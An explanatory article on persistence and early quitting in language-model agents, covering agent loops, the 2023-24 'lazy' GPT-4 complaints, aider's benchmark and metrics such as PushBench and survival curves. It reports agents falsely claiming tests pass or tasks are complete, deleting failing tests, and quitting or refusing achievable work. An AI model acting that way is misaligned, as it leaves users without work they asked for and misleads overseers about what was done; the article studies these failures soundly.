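# Persistence and early quitting in language model agents

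## What do persistence and early quitting mean in an agent run?

A language model is a program that produces text one fragment (a token) at a time. A language model agent is a model that can use tools to work through a task in many steps, for example by running commands, editing files or searching the web. Persistence is an agent's tendency to keep working while its task is unfinished and it still has budget, meaning the steps, tokens, money or time it may use. Early quitting is when the model chooses to stop before finishing an achievable task, although budget remains. The subject came up in 2023 and 2024, when users complained that chat assistants were "lazy", and it has become more important as agents have begun to work for hours at a time.

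For agents, it is often wrong to treat persisting as good and quitting as bad, though both terms carry those connotations from their use about people. Whether an agent quit at all depends on what ended the run, so it helps to look first at how runs end.

### The agent loop

An agent run is one attempt at a task by a model and its harness (also called a scaffold), the ordinary software that gives the model tools, manages what it reads and controls when the run may end. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from its own instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model answers with either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command". If it is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the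 model, and the cycle repeats. At each step the model works only from this text, called its context, which has a maximum length. When a conversation nears the maximum, the harness replaces the older part with something shorter, often a summary, and details can be lost.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example used in the rest of this section. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for auth.ts. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the source and test files, edits the source, then reruns the tests. All three now pass. Its last output is a sentence reporting the fix, with no tool call, and the loop ends.

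Suppose that after the edit, two tests pass and one still fails. The harness adds the failure message to the context and prompts the model for its next output, as before. Persistence and early quitting describe what the model does next.

### How a run ends

In Codex and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model ends the run by writing a message without calling a tool. The message may deliver the work or, as Bolin notes, be a question to the user. The model may also decline the request, which Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* lists under a separate code. Only these endings can count as quitting, because the model chooses them.

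A run can also end because something outside the model stops it. A developer can cap a Claude Code run by number of turns or by dollars spent, and a cap of two turns would have stopped the auth.ts run before the edit. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also offers limits on time, messages and tokens. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, runs that hit a limit still receive a score, nearly always "incorrect". The harness can also stop a run because a service fails, the context fills up, or the agent seems to be stuck in a loop. The *Agent Stuck Detector* in OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, can halt a run when the same action has produced the same result four times, or an error three times. A benchmark that reports only success and failure doesn't distinguish these runs from those in which the model gave up.

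It isn't always clear whether the model or the harness ended a run. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes models that announce a tool call in their text and then fail to make it. If the harness ends the loop at the first output without a tool call, this mistake ends the run and looks like quitting in the log. Inspect's standard agent avoids this by asking the model to explicitly call a "submit" tool. If the model stops calling tools without submitting, the harness sends a re-prompt, an automatic message that tells it to proceed or submit. So the same output would end a run in Claude Code but not in Inspect.

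Claude Code labels a run a "success" when the loop ends normally, which doesn't guarantee that the work is complete. A run that ends with a false claim that a test passes would presumably get the same label, unless the developer had added a verifier, a program that checks the work from outside.

### The models inside the loop

A chat model is a language model that its developer has tuned to give helpful replies in conversation. The developer starts with a network that has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text, trains it on example dialogues, and then usually adjusts it towards replies that human raters prefer. These raters mostly judge single replies or short exchanges. A chat model isn't trained to reason at length before answering, though a prompt can get it to write out some steps. It can run in an agent loop, but little of its training covers the late steps of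 a long task, such as the fortieth step of a repair.

A reasoning model is a language model trained further, by reinforcement learning, to reason at length before it answers or acts. It writes out an approach, checks it and backs up when it finds a mistake, often in text that the user never sees. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines reasoning models by their use of process reward models, which score individual steps of reasoning. That definition is narrower than the usual one and fits R1 badly, since DeepSeek mainly rewarded correct final answers. Long reasoning does not imply long work, because a model can reason for thousands of tokens about the failing test and then end the run without touching the file. The paper describes a similar pattern, "premature disengagement", in which the model stops because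 of its own prediction of what would happen, without feedback from the environment.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the final result of each attempt, not the individual steps. The model makes many attempts at the same task, and a checker scores each one, say 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise. In a simple version of the algorithm, every action in an attempt gets the same weight, which is that attempt's reward minus the group's average reward. Suppose two of eight attempts at the auth.ts bug succeed. The average is 0.25, so every action in the two successes gets a weight of 0.75, and training pushes up its probability, even if it was a pointless rerun. Every action in the six failures gets a weight of −0.25, and training pushes its probability down. No step is labeled as persistent, but if the successful attempts were mostly those that tried a second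 fix, second fixes become more common. An honest "I could not finish" and a false "all tests pass" both score 0, unless the designers add something that tells them apart.

### Five reactions to one failing test

Back in the run, the third test has just failed again. The model's next output might be any of the following.

| Next output | Persistence | Adaptation | Honesty about the result |
|---|---|---|---|
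| Reruns the same test command | Yes | No | No claim yet |
| Tries a different fix | Yes | Yes | No claim yet |
| Reports that all tests pass | No | No | False |
| Asks the user how to proceed | No, it hands back control | No | Honest, if it mentions the failure |
| Reports that it could not finish | No | No | Honest |

Adaptation means changing the approach after a failure instead of repeating the action that failed. The new approach is not always better. Rerunning a failed test once is reasonable if the test is flaky, meaning it passes and fails at random. An agent that deletes the failing test has also changed its approach, which is one reason to keep honesty in a separate column.

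Here, a message is honest if it matches the state of the code, whatever the model intended. A model that reports passing tests without running them has made a false report if they fail, even if it predicted that they would pass. Its run is a false completion, which means it ends with a claim that the task is finished when it is not. If the bug was fixable and budget remained, the run also counts as early quitting.

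*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies early endings differently. Its benchmark, PushBench, asks an agent for a fixed number of valid items. If the agent ends short of that number but claims to have finished, the run counts as false completion. If it ends without that claim, or asks the user a question, the run counts as premature stopping. Treating a question as a stop makes sense when the target is an explicit count. It would be a poor rule for auth.ts if the failing test contradicted the user's instructions, because only the user could say which was right.

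### Capability, coherence and adaptation

An agent may stop early because it can't do the work. Cai and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by making each item easy. In one family of tasks, the agent must search code repositories and submit 10, 25, 50 or 100 matching items. Many of their set-ups succeed at 10 items but fall to zero by 50 or 100, even though later items are presumably not much harder to recognise than earlier ones.

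That still does not make the shortfall a lack of persistence. In one set-up with the model gpt-5.4, about two thirds of the submissions were duplicates of items that the agent had already handed in. The agent was hard at work; it had lost track of what it had done. Coherence over a long context, the ability to keep the goal and one's own past actions straight as the text grows, is a separate matter from willingness to go on. A second family of tasks, made up of small data edits and checks, brings this out. A harness that refused to let the agent stop before the target completed no tasks at all. One that kept a list of pending, attempted and passed items completed 25–50% of them. (It also steered the agent to the next item, so it supplied more than a memory.)

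Runs on larger tasks are harder to classify. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks and looked at failed runs that the agents had ended themselves with a final answer. On the smallest tasks, 2.4% of these runs had met less than a quarter of their goals with more than half of the tool-call allowance unused. On the largest tasks, the share was 54.0%. These runs fit the definition of early quitting, because the model stopped with budget left and a scripted solution had shown that every task was achievable. The cause is unclear. The script had the rules of each business environment built in, and a model without them may not have known how to proceed. It may equally have lost count of how much was left.

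An agent can persist without adapting its approach. Liu and colleagues measured how often an agent that had failed a check on some goal later passed it. On the largest tasks, the recovery rate averaged 69.6% within three further checks and 73.0% within seven. The four extra checks added only 3.4 percentage points, as one would expect if many of the attempts repeated the same mistake, though the remaining goals may also just have been the hard ones. Some scoring schemes don't clearly separate persistence from adaptation. On the scale that Cuadron and colleagues use for overthinking, one example of the best possible score is a model that persistently retries similar configurations but waits for feedback each time. That is fair for what they set out to measure, but it rewards persistence whether or not the approach changes.

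The number of steps in a run doesn't show whether the agent persisted or quit early. Suppose an agent makes twenty tool calls after a test fails. It may have run one command twenty times, tried ten fixes and tested each, or reread files whose contents had dropped out of its summary. It may also have needed twenty calls for a repair that a more capable model makes in two. If it makes only two calls, it may have fixed the problem quickly or given up. The unit of counting also varies. A "turn" is a round of tool use in Claude Code's documentation and a single model response in Inspect's, while Bolin uses the word for everything between the user's request and the closing message, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

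*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares versions of a terminal agent (one that works through a command line) with different horizon settings. On one task, the 8K version succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13.0 rounds per run, while the 16K version succeeded in three of eight and averaged 23.1. Eight attempts are too few to rank the two versions, but they show that longer runs need not be more successful.

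### Stopping is not always a fault

Whether an agent should go on depends on the task as well as the agent, so the two have to be crossed.

| | The task is achievable | The task is impossible, or no longer worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent continues | Persistence, useful if the agent also adapts | Over-persistence |
| The agent stops before finishing | Early quitting | Correct stopping, if the report is honest |

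If the third test in auth.ts needs a database password that the agent does not have, no legitimate edit will make it pass, and the best the agent can do is report that it could not finish and explain why. Over-persistence can do damage as well as waste money. In failed runs on a web-scraping task, the 16K agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting fault, and then kept correcting it or introduced an error that broke the script.

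A fair test of stopping therefore needs situations where the agent should stop and situations where it should continue. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) starts each task once from a state that supports finishing and once from a state with something missing that the agent could still fix. From the incomplete states, the comparison harness let the agent stop without support in 40 of 66 runs, while a policy that requires evidence before stopping did so in none. A policy that never allowed stopping would look perfect on this measure alone, but the experiment also counts false continuations, in which the agent carries on from a state that was already complete.

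Whether a task counts as "achievable" in the table depends on which agent is attempting it. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) use simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to predict, from the first round of interaction onwards, that a run will fail, and have the harness abort it. Another model might be able to finish the same task, but for someone paying for this particular run, it still belongs in the right-hand column. Because the predictions are imperfect, the method lets the user choose what share of the runs that would eventually succeed must be allowed to continue. At a target of 90%, roughly one in ten of those runs may be cut off.

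## Why did users call chat models lazy in 2023 and 2024?

In November 2023, users of OpenAI's GPT-4 in ChatGPT began to complain that it was getting "lazy". They meant that it left out part of what they had asked for, or told them to do it themselves. These complaints concern something simpler than the agent runs described above, because in ChatGPT a person reads each reply and decides what to ask next.

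Digital Trends collected several cases late that month. Nick Dobos, an app developer, asked for the game Pong in SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for app interfaces, and got code with placeholders and to-do notes. The chatbot kept adding them after he told it to leave them out. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, compared new sessions with ones from July and found that the model could still identify the fix for his code but now explained it instead of making it. Matt Wensing asked for a list of dates up to 5 May 2024, and the chatbot first asked him for details such as the number of weeks in between.

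These are anecdotes, and CIO Dive reported that Mollick called his own testing "anecdotal". Some users had the opposite problem. Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, quotes one who asked for at most three or four sentences and got ten.

### OpenAI's response

On 8 December 2023, OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's account on X that it had heard the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier". It said that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change "certainly isn't intentional".

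This statement doesn't rule out an earlier change. Mollick was comparing November with July, and OpenAI had released a new version, GPT-4 Turbo, in early November. A model that had not changed since the 11th could still leave out more than the one before it. The statement also doesn't cover the system prompt, the text that a service places before the user's message and that ChatGPT's users normally don't see.

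The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* quotes follow-up posts in which OpenAI said that perhaps "only a subset of prompts" had got worse, and that such patterns can take a long time to notice. OpenAI also said that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ in writing style and refusal behavior, but it did not identify a cause.

On 25 January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced gpt-4-0125-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo for developers, "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task". The post includes no measurements of laziness before or after the change. On 4 February, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy". Nagpaul reported his statement along with news of a software update.

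### The winter break hypothesis

Someone replying to OpenAI's December post jokingly asked whether language models get seasonal depression. The idea was that the model might be giving shorter answers because it was December. Models learn from human writing, people may write less around the holidays, and a system prompt often contains the date.

Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal data company, tested this on GPT-4 Turbo, and Willison (2023) reproduces his post. Lynch asked the model to implement a piece of machine learning without libraries, using one system prompt with a date in May and another with a date in December. He collected 477 replies with each. The mean length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December (the post doesn't give the unit), and a t-test gave p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷.

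The difference is about 5%. If Lynch used an ordinary two-sided test, his figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 630. If reply lengths were also roughly normally distributed, a random May reply would be longer than a random December reply about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the month had no effect. A shift that small seems unlikely to produce missing methods and unfinished files.

Attempts to repeat the test gave mixed results at best. CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing it, but the article doesn't give their sample sizes. It also quotes Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who thought that training data written in December might really be less detailed, but that the difference was small and "could well just be due to chance".

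If Zaharia meant sampling noise, the tiny p-value is evidence against his explanation. But it only shows that these two prompts produced different lengths on this task, not that winter had anything to do with it. Dates in March and August might have produced just as large a difference, and Lynch's test couldn't rule that out.

Later work on other models suggests that this is a serious worry. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) ran six open models on four benchmarks, changing only the date in the system prompt. They used nine dates between 2024 and 2026. Depending on the model, the text differed in 38–81% of answer pairs, and the length changed by 5–27% on average. Lynch's 5% is at the bottom of that range. The comparison isn't exact, because Zahran and colleagues had each model always pick its most likely next token, so one changed word early on could change the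 rest of the answer. Lynch's averages over 477 replies should smooth out much of that effect.

Testing the hypothesis properly would require many dates in each season and many tasks. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) came closer by running nine models with every date of 2024, though it measured accuracy, not length. The correlation between accuracy and the date had a median of 0.02. That alone doesn't rule out a winter dip, because winter falls at both ends of the calendar year and a simple trend can miss it. But a dip common to all the models should have made their scores rise and fall together, and on a given date two models were on the same side of their yearly averages only 51% of the time, about what chance would give.

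Some models may still react to certain months. Zahran and colleagues found that January dates shifted the output of one small Llama model five times as much as the median date did, though their measure doesn't show whether the answers got shorter. The hypothesis remains unproven for GPT-4 Turbo in December 2023.

### Aider's laziness benchmark

The best measurements from this period come from Paul Gauthier, the developer of aider, a tool for editing code with a language model. GPT-4 Turbo was lazy on only two or three of the 133 short Python exercises in his existing benchmark, so in December 2023 he built a new one to provoke the problem. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes the new benchmark.

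A script searched nine popular open-source Python projects for long methods inside large classes and found 89 suitable files. Each task asks the model to move one such method out of its class and turn it into a standalone function, for example to take `_set_csrf_cookie` out of `CsrfViewMiddleware` and update the calls to it. This is mostly cutting and pasting. The main difficulty is that the model has to write out a long stretch of code in full, so a failure says relatively little about its skill as a programmer. (PushBench keeps its items easy for much the same reason.)

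Gauthier used Python's syntax tree to detect missing code. The tree has a node for every assignment, call or expression, but none for comments. If the model replaces the method's body with a comment such as "include original method body", the new function has far fewer nodes than the old method. The test checks that the function has roughly as many nodes as the method, that the file is still valid Python, and that the class is still there but smaller by about the size of the method. As Gauthier says, this isn't a rigorous test of correctness.

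He then compared two ways of asking for the edit. In aider's older format, SEARCH/REPLACE, the model quotes a block of existing code and writes its replacement. A unified diff, the default diff format in the version-control program git, marks each line to remove with a minus and each line to add with a plus. The scores below come from aider's own pages.

| Model | SEARCH/REPLACE | Unified diff |
|---|---|---|
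| GPT-4, June 2023 | 26% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 20% | 61% at first, 50.6% on the later leaderboard |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | Higher than the November model | 33.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, April 2024 | 21.4% | 34.1% |

Changing the format tripled the November model's score and cut the number of tasks with lazy comments from 12 to 4. Gauthier suspected that a diff reads like data for a program, and that the model is less likely to leave informal notes in it than in a message to a person. His scores fit that idea but aren't a direct test of it.

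The name "laziness benchmark" is slightly misleading because the score mixes incomplete work with editing errors. With the older format, the November model failed about 71 of the 89 tasks, but only 12 had lazy comments. With diffs, it passed about 36 more tasks, while the number with lazy comments fell by 8. Some of the other failures may have been omissions without a comment, but many were probably edits that aider couldn't apply or that broke the file.

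The June 2023 model's score gives some support to the people who said that GPT-4 had got worse. It scored 59% on all tasks, against 61% for its successor, but about 28% of the files were too long for its context, so it could not have scored above 72%. On the tasks it could read, it scored about 82%. However, the files it couldn't read were the longest and perhaps the hardest.

Users had been telling ChatGPT that they had no fingers, or promising it a tip, and some insisted that this helped. Gauthier also tested these appeals by adding a prompt saying that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and had a trauma about truncated code. Scores fell with both formats. CIO Dive mentions a user who got longer replies by offering a tip, which may well be true despite Gauthier's result, since a longer reply can still be missing code.

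OpenAI released a new GPT-4 Turbo in January 2024 to fix this laziness, but Aider's results show no sign that it did so for long edits. *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the new model beat the November one with SEARCH/REPLACE but did worse with unified diffs, the format in which both did best. Aider's *Refactoring leaderboard* lists the January model at 33.7% and the November model at 50.6%, or about 30 tasks against 45. The November model's score had dropped ten points since the first write-up, with no explanation, so gaps between single runs deserve some caution. The score also counts every kind of failure, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a lazier model.

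The problem continued into the spring of 2024. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) reports a score of 34% for the April model and calls it the laziest GPT-4 Turbo "by a significant margin", although the leaderboard puts the January model slightly lower. The April model scored 62% on the short exercises, close to the 63–66% of earlier GPT-4 models, so the drop was mostly in long edits.

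By October 2024, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic, had reached 92.1% on the leaderboard. Two early reasoning models from OpenAI, o1-preview and o1-mini, scored 75.3% and 44.9%. At least on this benchmark, a model didn't need training in long reasoning to write out all the code.

### Which explanations did anyone test?

Some users suspected that OpenAI was limiting output to save money. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* pointed out that a lazier chatbot would be cheaper to run, at a time when one estimate put ChatGPT's costs at nearly $700,000 a day. But nobody showed that OpenAI limited output for this reason. A hard limit on length would also explain the complaints poorly, because it would cut replies off at an arbitrary point. Dobos instead got code with placeholders in it, and Gauthier got much more complete code from the same model by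 changing the format.

A change in ChatGPT's hidden prompt is more plausible. Mollick suggested it at the time, and noted that the mobile app used a different prompt that led to shorter answers. Gauthier's results show that instructions can have a large effect on how much code the model leaves out. But the model also left out code when he used it through OpenAI's API, where aider supplies its own system prompt, so a change to ChatGPT's prompt can't be the full explanation.

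The remaining possible explanation is training. Earlier in 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from about 97% to under 3% in three months. *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be* recounts that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that the study had only asked about prime numbers. When they tried non-primes, the models did far better. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that fine-tuning, the extra training that follows the first phase, had changed how the model tended to respond but not necessarily what it could do.

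The same distinction fits Mollick's example, where the model could describe the fix but didn't make it. This explanation doesn't assume that anyone aimed for short replies. Fine-tuning for one purpose can have side effects elsewhere, as James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Testing the explanation would require comparing the model before and after each stage of training. Only OpenAI could do that, and its posts about laziness report no such comparison.

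The users may have changed rather than the model. In July 2023 Peter Welinder, then a vice president at OpenAI, suggested that heavy users may notice more faults over time, and Willison (2023) also thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off. This probably explains some of the complaints, but it can't explain Gauthier's missing code, because his tasks and tests were the same for every model. Showing people old and new replies without telling them which was which would have tested this explanation, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

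Outsiders also had little means of checking what they were using. In a later example, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to Claude models through the chat interface every day. On six days in September, Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data, and its comments were about 16% longer than usual. Anthropic was probably serving a different model or configuration under the same name. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement about November 2023, but it means an unchanged name is weak evidence that the model is still the same.

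### Short replies and abandoned tasks

Most of the evidence from 2023 is about single chat replies that left something out. This differs from early quitting because the user can ask for the rest and the work can continue. An agent could also write a file full of placeholders in one step and fill them in over the next ten. A model that writes a comment such as "implement method here" is also being honest about what is missing, unless it adds that the code is finished.

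Gauthier's refactoring scores don't show what a model does after a failed step. His older exercises show a little more, since aider returns the output of any failed tests and gives the model a second try. But that second try is automatic, so the model doesn't choose whether to continue.

The complaint closest to early quitting is a story in Nagpaul's article. ChatGPT told a user that it couldn't browse the internet, the user typed "yes you can", and it seemed to remember that it could. The model had turned down a task it could do, and the user did by hand what a re-prompt does automatically. An agent facing a failing test has tools, a record of what it has tried and a reason to doubt its approach. None of the 2023 tests measured whether the models that left out method bodies would also have given up in that situation.

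## How is persistence measured?

The tests of 2023 couldn't measure persistence. To measure it, researchers need runs that the model can end itself while it has budget left and could still finish the task. With most methods, researchers observe only some of these conditions and assume the rest, so the same run can look persistent under one method and like early quitting under another.

### Labels for failed runs

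The most direct method is to read the logs of failed runs and label the reason for each failure. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has used labels such as premature abandonment and repeating failed actions. A reader can notice things that an automated count misses, such as that an agent's tenth fix is the same as its first. But some runs fit two labels. If an agent repeats a command thirty times and then stops, one reader may call it repetition and another abandonment.

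Labels on failed runs also don't measure how often a model quits. Suppose one model fails 50 of 100 tasks, including 10 it abandoned, while a better model fails 10 of the same tasks, including 4 it abandoned. Abandonment makes up 20% of the first model's failures and 40% of the second's, even though the second model abandoned fewer tasks.

Some researchers use a language model to label logs because there are too many for people to read. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) does this for a game based on the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, a model can take one marshmallow, which ends the game, or wait. If it waits to the end, it gets two. Two of the authors read 100 of the messages that models wrote just before taking the marshmallow early, and sorted the stated reasons into seven categories, such as impulse, fatigue and weighing costs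 against benefits. Gemini 3.0 Flash then classified all 14,025 messages. When two of the authors checked 200 of its labels, the agreement was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

That agreement shows that the labels describe the text well, but not that the stated reason is why the model stopped. Some models were told to play a child or an elderly person, and their stated reasons fit the role. Impulse accounted for 53.8% of early stops by "children", and cost-benefit reasoning for 63.8% of those by "seniors". The share of stops attributed to fatigue rose to 19.7% in the last six steps, though nothing in the game could tire a model. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing the way people write about waiting. The overthinking score of Cuadron and colleagues also depends on a language model reading the log, so it may have the same problem.

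### The share of the budget used

A simpler method is to divide the number of steps an agent took by the number it could have taken. Liu and colleagues used a version of this when they counted agents that stopped with more than half of their tool calls unused. Like all step counts, this measure doesn't distinguish useful work from a loop. In PushBench, Cai and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini on 36 item-collection tasks in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. The model used up its budget in 33 of them but averaged only about five valid items, because most of its submissions were duplicates.

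It is more informative to let the model end some runs but not others, and compare the two. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models this way in three simulated environments. In Mystery Grid, the agent moves around a grid and works out how each of five letters affects its score or energy. In Sequence Exploration, it enters pairs of letter sequences and tries to find the five hidden rules that transform them. In the Alien Genetics Laboratory, it crosses organisms that have three sets of genes and works out how they inherit traits.

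In the fixed condition, the agent had to take 50 steps (25 in the laboratory) before it could submit its answer. In the free condition, it could answer at any time. The table gives the average number of tool calls per run, with the fixed condition first. Tool calls include taking notes and running code, which don't count as steps.

| Model | Mystery Grid | Sequence Exploration | Alien Genetics Laboratory |
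|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 88 → 91 | 54 → 18 | Unclear → 133 |
| Kimi K2 | 85 → 63 | 67 → 18 | 54 → 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 → 110 | 93 → 22 | 71 → 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 → 72 | 85 → 23 | 69 → 33 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89 → 138 | 99 → 25 | 66 → 17 |

(For GLM-4.5 in the laboratory, Luo and colleagues print the same fixed figure as for the grid, probably by mistake.)

In Sequence Exploration, all five models stopped much earlier when they were allowed to. They averaged fewer than 25 calls of any kind, so they ran fewer than half of the 50 experiments that the fixed condition required. But in Mystery Grid, three of the five made more calls when they were free to stop. Qwen3 made 138 calls there and 17 in the laboratory. A model's chosen stopping point seems to depend on the task as much as on the model, and a single persistence score per model would hide the differences between tasks.

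Stopping sooner didn't always lower scores. Qwen3's score in Sequence Exploration fell by 6.44 points when it could stop, as one would expect from early quitting. But DeepSeek-V3 made about a sixth as many calls in the laboratory and scored slightly higher. Gemini gained about 4 points in both the grid and the laboratory while making fewer calls. Luo and colleagues think that the fixed number of steps was too small for it. That could be right, but only if Gemini used more of its calls for experiments and fewer for notes and code when it could choose when to stop.

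Extra steps didn't reliably help. With limits from 25 to 150 steps, GLM-4.5's score in the grid peaked at 7.30 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150, and in the laboratory it did best with 25. So the free runs show where models stop on their own, but not whether they would have solved the task by continuing. People scored higher, so the tasks are achievable, though perhaps not for these models.

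A lack of ability is also easy to mistake for a lack of persistence. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues varied the number of hidden rules in the grid from one to five and let GLM-4.5 explore without limit. Its score fell from 34.4% of the maximum to 5.6%, and they concluded that agents struggle to sustain their reasoning over long horizons. However, each rule was worth 20 points, so the model earned 6.9 points with one rule and 5.6 points with two, three, four or five. Scores like these could result if the model found one rule a little over a quarter of the time and never found a second, even if its reasoning did not get worse during the run.

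### Quotas checked by a verifier

PushBench measures stopping against an explicit target. Cai and colleagues define a task as a tuple (E, T, V, N, B). E is the environment, such as a copy of a code repository that the agent can search. T is the objective, V is a verifier that returns 1 for a valid item and 0 for an invalid one, N is the target number of items, and B is the budget. If D is the set of distinct items that the agent has submitted so far, then

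verified count = |{x ∈ D : V(x) = 1}|

or in words, the number of distinct valid items. The task is complete when this count reaches N. Below N, an ending counts as a false completion if the agent claims to have finished, and as premature stopping otherwise. When the agent reports a count, its normalized error is

|reported count − verified count| / max(1, N)

Suppose the target is 50. The agent submits 48 items, including 8 duplicates and 4 invalid items, then stops and says that it has collected 48. Removing the duplicates and invalid items leaves a verified count of 36, so the error is (48 − 36)/50 = 0.24. The agent is 14 items short, but only two short by its own count. This run counts as premature stopping because the agent's own count is below the target. If the agent had also said that the task was complete, the run would count as a false completion.

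Cai and colleagues keep the items easy so that a shortfall is unlikely to be due to lack of skill. An agent that fixes 36 of 50 difficult bugs may be unable to fix the rest, but one that has found 36 files matching a simple description can presumably find a 37th.

Even when items are easy, an agent can fall short for reasons other than quitting. The budget falls from 3 steps per item on the smallest tasks (30 steps for 10 items) to 1.8 on the largest (180 steps for 100), although an agent can submit several items in one step. In the second family of tasks, the small data edits and checks, gpt-5.4 had no items accepted in 96 runs without progress tracking, even though some targets were as low as three. Losing count can't explain this, because there were no accepted items to count. Cai and colleagues describe loops in which agents kept inspecting files without submitting anything, and in half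 of the 96 runs the agent wasn't able to stop early. These failures are therefore weak evidence about quitting.

### How much of the quitting is lost bookkeeping?

The item-collection tasks are better evidence. Cai and colleagues used them to compare three versions of the harness. The standard version lets the agent stop at any time. The gated version does not end the run until the verified count reaches the target. The tracking version also records the items the agent has submitted and the search pages it has seen. The table gives success rates over 36 tasks.

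| Model and agent software | Standard | Gated | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini, PushBench's own | 2.8% | 8.3% | 72.2% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, LangGraph | 8.3% | 2.8% | 72.2% |
| gpt-4.1, PushBench's own | 30.6% | 33.3% | 72.2% |
| gpt-4.1, LangGraph | 30.6% | 38.9% | 72.2% |
| gpt-5.4, PushBench's own | 30.6% | 47.2% | 69.4% |
| gpt-5.4, LangGraph | 16.7% | 22.2% | 77.8% |

The gate alone changed the success rate by −6 to +17 percentage points. The largest gain suggests that some gpt-5.4 runs had ended while the agent could still have finished. In most of the other rows, agents that couldn't stop kept submitting duplicates.

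The tracking harness raises success to 69–78%. Besides keeping records, it moves a repeated search on to the next unseen page and stores items that turn up in searches so that it can submit them. Cai and colleagues tested these parts separately with gpt-4.1 in LangGraph. Filtering out duplicates did no better than the gate's 39%. Tracking search pages raised success to 44%, with or without the filter, and storing the items raised it to 72%. So most of the gain over the gate came from software that did part of the agent's job.

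A better way to test whether agents quit early because they lose track of their work is to give them a record of it and leave them free to stop. Cai and colleagues did this with a memory for LangGraph that lists earlier actions, submitted items and searched pages. With gpt-5.4, successes rose from 6 to 26 out of 36, premature stops fell from 21 to 10, and runs that used up their budget fell from 9 to none. In this set-up, losing track of the work seems to have caused roughly half of the premature stops.

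That estimate comes from one run per task, and the memory may have changed the agent's behavior in other ways. The estimate also doesn't carry over to weaker models. With gpt-4.1-mini, the same memory raised premature stops from none to 21, while successes went from 3 to 2. Without the memory, the model had filled its budget with duplicates, and with it the model often stopped instead.

Cai and colleagues also tested two commercial agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and the command-line version of Codex with gpt-5.4. Each solved 7 of 9 tasks with a target of 50 items, but only 3 of 9 with a target of 100. A missing record is a less convincing explanation here, because the agents could check their status with the verifier at any time. Adding a checklist to the prompt for tracking accepted items, duplicates and the remaining count did not change the number of successes. However, the average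 verified count stayed high when the target was 100, and a run that ends with 95 items is scored as a failure, the same as one that ends with 5.

### Survival curves and hazard rates

Survival analysis can show when in a run agents tend to stop, which success rates don't. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live after a treatment when some patients are still alive at the end of the study. For agents, the event studied is the model choosing to stop before the task is done. A run that reaches its budget limit is censored, meaning that the model hadn't quit by then but might have quit later.

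Here are six invented runs.

| Run | Ended after | Reason | Runs still going just before | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 calls | Model quit | 6 | 1/6 | 0.83 |
| B | 20 calls | Budget ran out | 5 | 0 | 0.83 |
| C | 30 calls | Model quit | 4 | 1/4 | 0.63 |
| D | 40 calls | Budget ran out | 3 | 0 | 0.63 |
| E | 50 calls | Model quit | 2 | 1/2 | 0.31 |
| F | 60 calls | Budget ran out | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |

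The hazard at a given point is the probability that a run still going will quit there. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the survival curve is the product of the probabilities of not quitting at each point so far. After 50 calls, it is 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.31.

Simply counting the three of six runs that never quit would give a different answer, a persistence rate of half. That count treats B and D as persisting, although they ended after 20 and 40 calls and either might have quit before 50 if it had been able to continue. Leaving out the censored runs would be worse, because every remaining run quit. The area under the curve gives the average number of calls before quitting, up to some limit. Here it is about 42 calls within the first 60.

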